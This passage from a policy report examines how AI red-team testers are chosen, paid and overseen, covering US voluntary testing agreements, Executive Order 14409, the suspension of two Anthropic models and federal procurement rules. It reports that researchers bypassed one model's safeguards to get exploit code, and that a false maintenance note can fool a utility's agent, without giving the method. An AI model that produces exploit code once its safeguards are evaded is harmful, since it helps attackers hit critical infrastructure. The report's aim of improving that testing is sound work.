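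Back-checks could also catch invented work. The checker can rerun the attacks in the report and confirm that the tester made the number of attempts it claimed. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, a tester that files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

Random assignment needs enough testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model well, so a lottery might choose one with no expertise in the danger being tested for. Random assignment makes more sense for hundreds of utilities using similar products, because the testing is more standard and many firms could learn to do it.

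The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI red teaming by itself. Plants cut their pollution because the regulator would punish them if an honest report showed very high levels. An honest red-team report will have much less effect if the developer can ignore it without losing customers or facing a penalty.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much like Gujarat's. A law would make developers pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the tester. A developer could object to a tester that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. There are American precedents. Drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

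*Who Can Say No?* (2026) also recommends a pooled fund run by an independent body, but argues that developers could start one by contract, without a new law. That would be quicker, but a developer that disliked its results could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust that protects the board from day-to-day pressure, but the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust. Even a mandatory pool leaves testers dependent on the industry as a whole, though no single developer can punish them.

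Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers might pay instead, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They found little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, and didn't recommend one.

Assigning testers entirely at random may be unwise where few are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee first rule out testers without the right skills or security, then rotate among the rest or hold a competition. A random draw among qualified testers would be harder to manipulate than a competition and would still avoid assigning a chatbot specialist to test an AI system at a water plant.

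Paying testers for each flaw they find would encourage them to look hard, but it could distort the work. At $10,000 per flaw, a tester who reports 20 trivial flaws earns $200,000, while one who spends the same time finding a way to empty the town's water tank earns $10,000. Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying more for more failures, and would pay testers for completing agreed stages of work. Gujarat's bonus, by contrast, rewarded accuracy, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating.

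For an AI version of that bonus, the fund could hide ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system and pay more to testers who found more of them. The results would also give a very rough estimate of d, the chance that a test catches a flaw. A tester who finds seven of the ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

Accreditation can still keep out incompetent testers. Kalkar and colleagues propose accrediting each organization only for particular kinds of test, and inserting simulated cases into its ordinary work without telling the evaluators. They would also ban testers from selling repairs or advice to the companies they test, because a tester might otherwise be lenient with a developer in the hope of a larger consulting contract.

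Someone also has to check the testers' work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have such a body review a random sample of tests, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. A tester whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense.

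NASA uses a similar separation for software that could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* describes how a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software. A pooled fund provides only the budget. The testers also need their own methods, and managers who don't answer to the people releasing the product.

### Research centers as outside assessors

Government testing can have a conflict of interest even when no developer pays for it. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The official best placed to notice a misplaced threshold is therefore the one who set it. Once a model is covered, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before selected partners get the model. In its October 2026 proposal, the Federation of American Scientists argues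 that nobody outside this process can catch a technical error.

The proposal would have the Defense Department name federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and defense contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision.

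This solves one payment problem but may create another, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers that do the assessments and also sponsors their other work. A center that kept disagreeing with the NSA might worry about its next contract. An office outside the department could reduce that worry by assigning the centers and having a second center recheck some of their work.

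There is a reasonable case for keeping the work classified and inside government. The test tasks may include working attacks on real software, or reveal which foreign hacking methods the United States knows about. A published threshold would show developers how to stay just below it. Each additional organization is another place where secrets can leak. A ten-day outside review would use a third of the 30-day window. IAPS told NIST in 2024 that some expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear threats is concentrated in government agencies. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement and security clearances.

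These are good reasons to keep the tests from the public, but they don't require one official to both set and apply the standard. Research center staff can hold the same clearances as NSA staff. The outside assessment seems worth the extra time, provided it has a firm deadline and the NSA doesn't control the assessors' budget.

### Too few testers

All of these arrangements need qualified testers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The combined workforce would fall well short of the 1,200 testers needed to test 300 utilities every quarter.

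Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. A common rule in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To stay under 15%, a tester needs at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Many of the best-qualified people have also worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the developer from leading an audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's supervision.

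Testers and developers also tend to know one another. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people with the same friends and the same ideas about AI risk will overlook the same problems. Recruiting more widely would help with both this and the shortage of testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers. Recruits could also come from conventional security testing, which already has a large workforce. For the pump agent, a controls engineer who has learned some AI may be more useful than an AI specialist with no experience of pumps.

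### Keeping secrets without burying findings

A tester with deep access could leak an unreleased model, its training methods, or an unfixed flaw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* considers leaks of proprietary information unlikely but possible. The damage could be large, since anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards.

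Charnock and colleagues argue that testing on the developer's premises can be safer than sending sensitive material out. The developer can supervise the testers, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what leaves the building. It can also vet them beforehand and make them wait before they join a competitor. Another option is to divide the sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

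Testers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass them. Testers can hide distinctive pieces of text in their materials, which would later show whether a model had trained on them. Special hardware may eventually make it possible to run a private test on a private model without revealing either. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried this with a small model that wasn't in commercial use, but it isn't efficient enough for frontier models yet.

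Developers can also use confidentiality as an excuse to hide bad results. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details from a public report, but the tester would keep editorial control and say whether the missing details mattered to the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, relevant findings to operators, and a short statement to the public. The water utility could then learn that a false maintenance note can fool its agent, and how to guard against one, without seeing how the developer trained the model.

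A developer might still refuse to show testers something they need. Kalkar and colleagues would let testers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding records.

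## Voluntary testing agreements with the federal government

No general federal law requires a developer to give testers access to its models, so federal officials have usually had to ask when they wanted to test a new one. Even CAISI, the government's own testing body, needs the developer's consent.

Under a typical agreement, the developer hands over a model early and sometimes provides staff to help the testers. In return it gets free findings from specialists, some of whom may have seen classified evidence of how foreign hackers work. It may also earn goodwill from officials who buy and regulate AI. Some developers probably hope for lighter rules, though there is no such promise in Executive Order 14409 or in NIST's announcements of its agreements.

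Voluntary agreements can work because free government testing can make extra tests worthwhile for the developer. In the earlier example, $2 million of extra testing was worth only $1.2 million to a large developer. If government testers do the work for free and the developer spends only $200,000 of staff time helping them, the developer comes out $1 million ahead. But if each day of delay costs $500,000 in lost sales, two days of delay wipe out that gain. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer government tests that run alongside their own.

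Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether the exchange offers companies enough to make the executive order effective. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own red teaming. Developers that expect their answers to be embarrassing therefore have the most reason not to participate.

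Four such arrangements now exist, and they overlap.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What the developer does | Penalty for backing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Red-teams its more powerful new models and has outsiders do so too | None |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Gives access before and after release | None announced |
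| Framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | No public list | Gives up to 30 days' access to a covered frontier model | None in the order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Hires an outside auditor and sets internal controls | None |

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team models internally and externally for risks including biological and nuclear threats, hacking, and harm to society. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

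The July text covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Under a strict reading, a company that stayed behind the frontier could keep releasing models without having to test any of them. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which mostly closed that gap. It still left out weaker new models, such as a small one that might run the water utility's chlorine assistant.

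Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done to meet the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. They then looked for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search engine to find more. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and press reports and leaks didn't count.

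The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Three of the indicators covered the red-teaming commitment: whether the company had tested its models internally, whether outsiders had tested them, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. The only possible scores on red teaming were therefore 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Even a score of 100% would show only that a company had documented the right kinds of test, not how thorough those tests were.

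Some scores may be too low, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might have a good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A bigger problem for judging voluntary commitments as a policy lever is that the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell from the scores how much testing the commitments added. Google and Microsoft, for example, had both described their red teams publicly by 2023 and would probably have kept them without any promise to the White House.

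Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments' design, since there was no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check the results. For example, companies could publish a report after six months on what they had done.

### Agreements with CAISI

The 2023 commitments let each company choose its outside testers. In August 2024 two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to government testing in memorandums of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.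 The memorandums weren't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models.

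These testers get better access than most outsiders. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give them models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The developer doesn't have to act on the findings, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Both announcements mention testing after release, but neither sets a retest interval. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency and didn't include every frontier developer. Meta and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, weren't in the May announcement either.

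The number of evaluations shows that CAISI does a lot of testing for a small office. To judge whether the testing makes models safer, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws it found and how many of those the developers fixed before release.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build a more formal system. Under section 3, they develop the classified benchmarks that the director of the NSA uses to designate covered frontier models. A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still in development.

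If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The framework must also protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

The 30-day period in the Federal Register text is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and public release. Section 3 covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

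Section 3 calls for benchmarks but doesn't mention red teaming. The agencies may also attack a model's safeguards once they have access, but the order doesn't require them to.

In July the Congressional Research Service identified several other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money and left unclear who would do technical work such as building the benchmarks. Developers' freedom to decline could be the most serious gap, because attackers can choose a model that nobody tested. The lack of money also matters because 30 days of access achieves little if the agency has nobody free to run the tests.

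The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

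On June 12, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

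Lutnick hadn't ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It added that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards before the launch.

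Anthropic then tested Amazon's findings on other models. Several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model not covered by any of these agreements. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it by repeating the tests. If the result is right, the suspension cut legitimate users off from both models while doing very little to limit attackers.

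Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

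By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after this change. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, although the commerce secretary had treated the safeguards as a reason to restrict the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that no review was required.

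There was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models holds up, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale the government had accepted in advance might have settled the argument before anyone lost access.

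Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, but the company announced it on the day the controls ended.

### How voluntary the testing is

Developers don't have to sign testing agreements, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 showed that the government can take a model off the market without one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the suspension as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

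The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company confidentially that it needs a license. He cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. He also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't already have that power.

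The department might reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

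The government's legal claim was doubtful, but Anthropic complied the same day. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test the government's reading of the law.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. In late June, at the government's request, it gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It released the models publicly on July 9. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this preview "government-mandated", while Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes a request. OpenAI may not have seen much difference between a request and a mandate so soon after Anthropic's shutdown. It had already complained that the reviews weren't sustainable.

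Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although section 3 gives nobody the power to approve a model. Signing an agreement is still voluntary, but "voluntary" poorly describes what happens when the government objects to a leading model. Two cases in one month don't prove that this practice will last. Developers of less capable models can probably ignore the system.

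The threat of suspension also gives developers only a limited reason to cooperate. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day, so an 18-day suspension costs $180 million. If early government testing cuts the chance of suspension from 10% to 5%, it is worth $9 million to the developer, less than one day's sales. Anthropic's case suggests the reduction could be even smaller, since the company worked with government testers before launch and its model was suspended three days after.

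The government could make cooperation more attractive by publishing which kinds of findings would justify a suspension and giving developers a fixed time to fix the problems first. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether the government should intervene at all, partly because only a few companies' models might be approved, but argues that any intervention should be predictable.

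### The unpublished framework

The framework due on August 1 was a chance to provide that predictability. On August 3, a White House official announced that the voluntary cyber tests were final but didn't explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms.

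Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

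This secrecy probably harms small developers most. OpenAI and Anthropic have seen the framework and talk to officials regularly. A small lab that wasn't at the meeting can't tell how close its model is to the threshold, how long a review would take, or what protection its trade secrets would get. It can ask the government for a decision under section 3, but without knowing what would follow if the answer were yes. Investors may then prefer a larger company that knows the rules.

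Operators face a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so the water utility can't tell whether it qualifies or what it would need to change. The group wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization does.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests and the threshold secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of models reviewed, the average length of a review, or the steps a developer has to follow. With the first two figures, outsiders could at least tell whether anyone was using the system.

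### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. The companies committed to stronger internal controls, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. The accord also encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards together.

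The government then set up the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

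| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

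Voluntary terms can take effect quickly. The companies' first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, whereas the latest version of the grid security standard won't take effect until two years after federal regulators approved it. Voluntary terms are also easier to change. NIST says the drafters of CAISI's agreements left room to respond quickly as AI advances, and Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise instead of concentrating on legal risk. Such promises can also outlast a change of government, as the 2023 commitments did when President Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI.

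Speed matters a great deal when a supplier might change models every four months. But a company can drop a voluntary promise as quickly as it made it. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that this could work, but nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety and choose who judges it. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and which Clayton dealt with when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board, and Nguyen would similarly bring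 in hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups.

Under the accord, an AI developer that dislikes its new organization's standards could leave, whereas brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

Companies that promise to hire auditors each choose and pay their own, which is the problem that Gujarat fixed. The published commitments also don't set a deadline for the audits. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired on December 31 will probably have little to show a board committee that meets by January 31.

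The pledge doesn't specify red teaming either, so an auditor might never attack a model. To judge whether a company's audit is rigorous, outsiders would need to know who the auditor is, which models and records it can examine, and whether it may publish its findings.

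## Testing as a condition of selling to the government

Unlike a voluntary promise, a contract term has consequences for a company that breaks it. Federal agencies award more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for the Georgetown research center CSET. An agency that makes red teaming a condition of sale can offer a vendor money to do the test and withdraw the money if the vendor doesn't do it.

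### From a memo to a vendor's test

Suppose the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs federal dams and pumping plants, wants to buy the same pump agent as the water utility. The White House budget office, OMB, could issue a memo telling agencies to buy such systems only after a red-team test. That memo would bind the bureau but not the vendor, so the contracting officer, who signs for the government, would have to put the requirement in a contract clause. The clause might require an independent test on a simulated plant before delivery, and another before each new model goes live.

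The vendor hires testers and sends their report to the bureau, where an official decides whether to accept it. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an AI system that an agency operates as an information system also needs an authorization to operate, which is an official's decision to let it run. An official who can't tell a thorough report from a thin one will probably approve both.

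Once the agent is running, the bureau monitors it and arranges the retests. If the vendor skips one, the bureau can withhold payment or end the contract, depending on the contract's terms. Lying about a test is riskier because, under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

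The False Claims Act does much less about a poor test that the vendor describes truthfully. In the earlier example of a contract worth $1.5 million to the developer, a token test left it $0.9 million better off than a thorough one. Suppose the agency checks some reports and cancels the contract whenever it finds a token test. The developer will switch to the thorough test only if the chance of a check exceeds 60%, because 0.60 × $1.5 million equals the token test's $0.9 million advantage. If the agency can check only one report in five, it needs a penalty of more than $3 million on top of the cancellation to make the developer switch.

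### MITRE's proposal

In its July 2024 memo, MITRE recommended that independent parties red-team every high-risk AI system before an executive agency acquires it, and again while the agency is using it. MITRE argued that the president could start immediately because the administration already has authority over what agencies buy and use. NIST and other agencies would develop standards requiring red teaming for the government and relevant contractors.

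MITRE suggested a fast timetable. In its first 100 days, the new administration would find out which agencies and companies already had good red teams, and would warn contractors that mandates were coming. Within six months, agencies would begin independent tests and share the results across government. Within a year, the administration would publish as much as it could. Each system would come with an "AI bill of materials", a record of where its models and data came from. If someone found a flaw in the model behind the pump agent, the bureau could tell from this record that its own pumps were affected.

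MITRE expressly left funding out of the memo, which is a serious gap because qualified testers are scarce. If agencies had to test every high-risk purchase but couldn't find enough testers, they would have to delay purchases, accept token tests or grant waivers. MITRE might gain from a testing mandate because it runs federally funded research centers that could do some of the work. However, it has no shareholders and is not allowed to lobby.

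### When contractors graded themselves

The Defense Department has already tried to raise security standards through contracts. At first it let suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity, with poor results. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found many security controls missing, including some of the most basic. A 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers identified hundreds of unmet requirements.

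In a survey of 300 defense suppliers that year, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. At most 19% of the claims (13 divided by 70) were therefore correct. Some suppliers may have lied and others may have misunderstood the rules. Self-attestation would probably work even worse for red teaming, because the thoroughness of a test is a matter of judgment, unlike a yes-or-no requirement such as whether staff need a second password.

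The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have sent auditors to most suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, argued that private auditors would in effect decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After receiving 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

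Auditing those suppliers was still expensive. The department estimates that a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, while an outside assessment and certification costs $37,000. For 80,000 companies, the $22,700 difference adds up to about $1.8 billion a year, not counting the cost of fixing anything. The department's contract rule took effect only in November 2025, and outside certification is due to phase in from November 2026, seven years after the audit of the nine contractors. An AI supplier that changed models every four months would have used 21 models in that time.

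Third-party auditing worked better for cloud computing. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a private auditor examines a cloud product and reports to the government, which decides whether to authorize it. Schoemaker thinks AI could follow this example because the auditor would also examine a single product, not a whole company's practices. That makes sense for the AI model, but the bureau would still need to test its own plant and alarms.

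Schoemaker wants agencies to reserve audits for riskier systems, which requires rules with more than one or two levels of risk. He pointed out that OMB's 2024 rules required the same precautions for a sorting arm on an assembly line as for the seeker that guides a missile. The current rules have a single "high-impact" category, which doesn't separate the two any better.

He also recommends training the staff who buy and oversee AI before the requirements start. The cybersecurity requirements became mandatory for suppliers by 2017, but the Defense Department didn't introduce annual training for the employees who manage these programs until 2020. In 2023 its inspector general found that staff still weren't completing the training consistently. If an agency repeated this delay with AI, its officials would be approving red-team reports they didn't know how to read.

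### What OMB requires

OMB issued two memos in April 2025 that remain in force. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which replaced the 2024 memo M-24-18, covers how they buy it. Both 2025 memos require testing, but neither requires red teaming.

| Memo | Testing it requires | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on using AI | A test before any high-impact use, then testing and periodic human review "where feasible" | Agencies with a waiver from their own chief AI officer; approved small pilots; intelligence agencies |
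| M-25-22, on buying AI | Tests of vendors' proposals "to the greatest extent practicable"; contracts that let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter | Intelligence agencies; buyers of AI for national security systems; buyers of common products with some AI built in, such as a word processor |

OMB mentions red teaming in M-25-22 only in a footnote, as an example of a general testing method that the memo doesn't govern. In M-25-21, OMB lists deliberate manipulation of an AI system as a source of risk, but for pre-deployment testing it asks only for tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". The bureau could decide that a false maintenance note is to be expected and test for it, but it doesn't have to. OMB's 2024 memo on agency AI use at least encouraged agencies to ask generative AI vendors for red-team results.

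The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. These safeguards are reasonable, but the officer works for the agency that wants the system and has a duty to promote AI. The officer may be most tempted to grant a waiver when the agency depends heavily on a product, which is also when a hidden flaw could do the most damage.

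The memos also conflict on how to keep test questions secret. In M-25-21, OMB lets an agency without access to a model send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. In M-25-22, OMB says the vendor shouldn't have access to the data an agency uses for independent evaluations. The bureau should follow M-25-22 here and keep its false maintenance notes from the vendor.

Under M-25-22, vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, the results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. But OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it. For the pump agent, a mandatory test before each update would be among the most valuable terms in the contract.

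The purchasing memo covers contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and older contracts that agencies have extended since then. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the required practices for high-impact uses, and must stop any use that doesn't comply. Outsiders can count the public waivers, but the count doesn't show whether systems without waivers were tested well. All the audit evidence Schoemaker collected is about cybersecurity, so it gives reason to worry about the AI memos but doesn't measure how well agencies are following them.

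In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which tells agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo is mainly about the content of a model's answers, so a model could satisfy it and still be easy for an attacker to manipulate.

### The new GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft AI clause for those contracts. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA soon postponed the clause and extended the comment period. GSA released a revised draft in June, received more than 75 further comments, and issued the final version in late September.

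The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a change that GSA can make to its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA can rescind the clause or turn it into a permanent regulation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. This would include the pump agent, which uses a language model to read the bureau's maintenance notes.

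GSA's clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could include automated attacks in these assessments, but GSA doesn't require it to. The clause also doesn't require the vendor to hire a red team.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) highlights two other terms. The government can run its own benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the vendor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for this. The bureau could therefore test the pump agent with its real settings and data sources, not just a demonstration copy, though it would still need an isolated duplicate for any dangerous attack.

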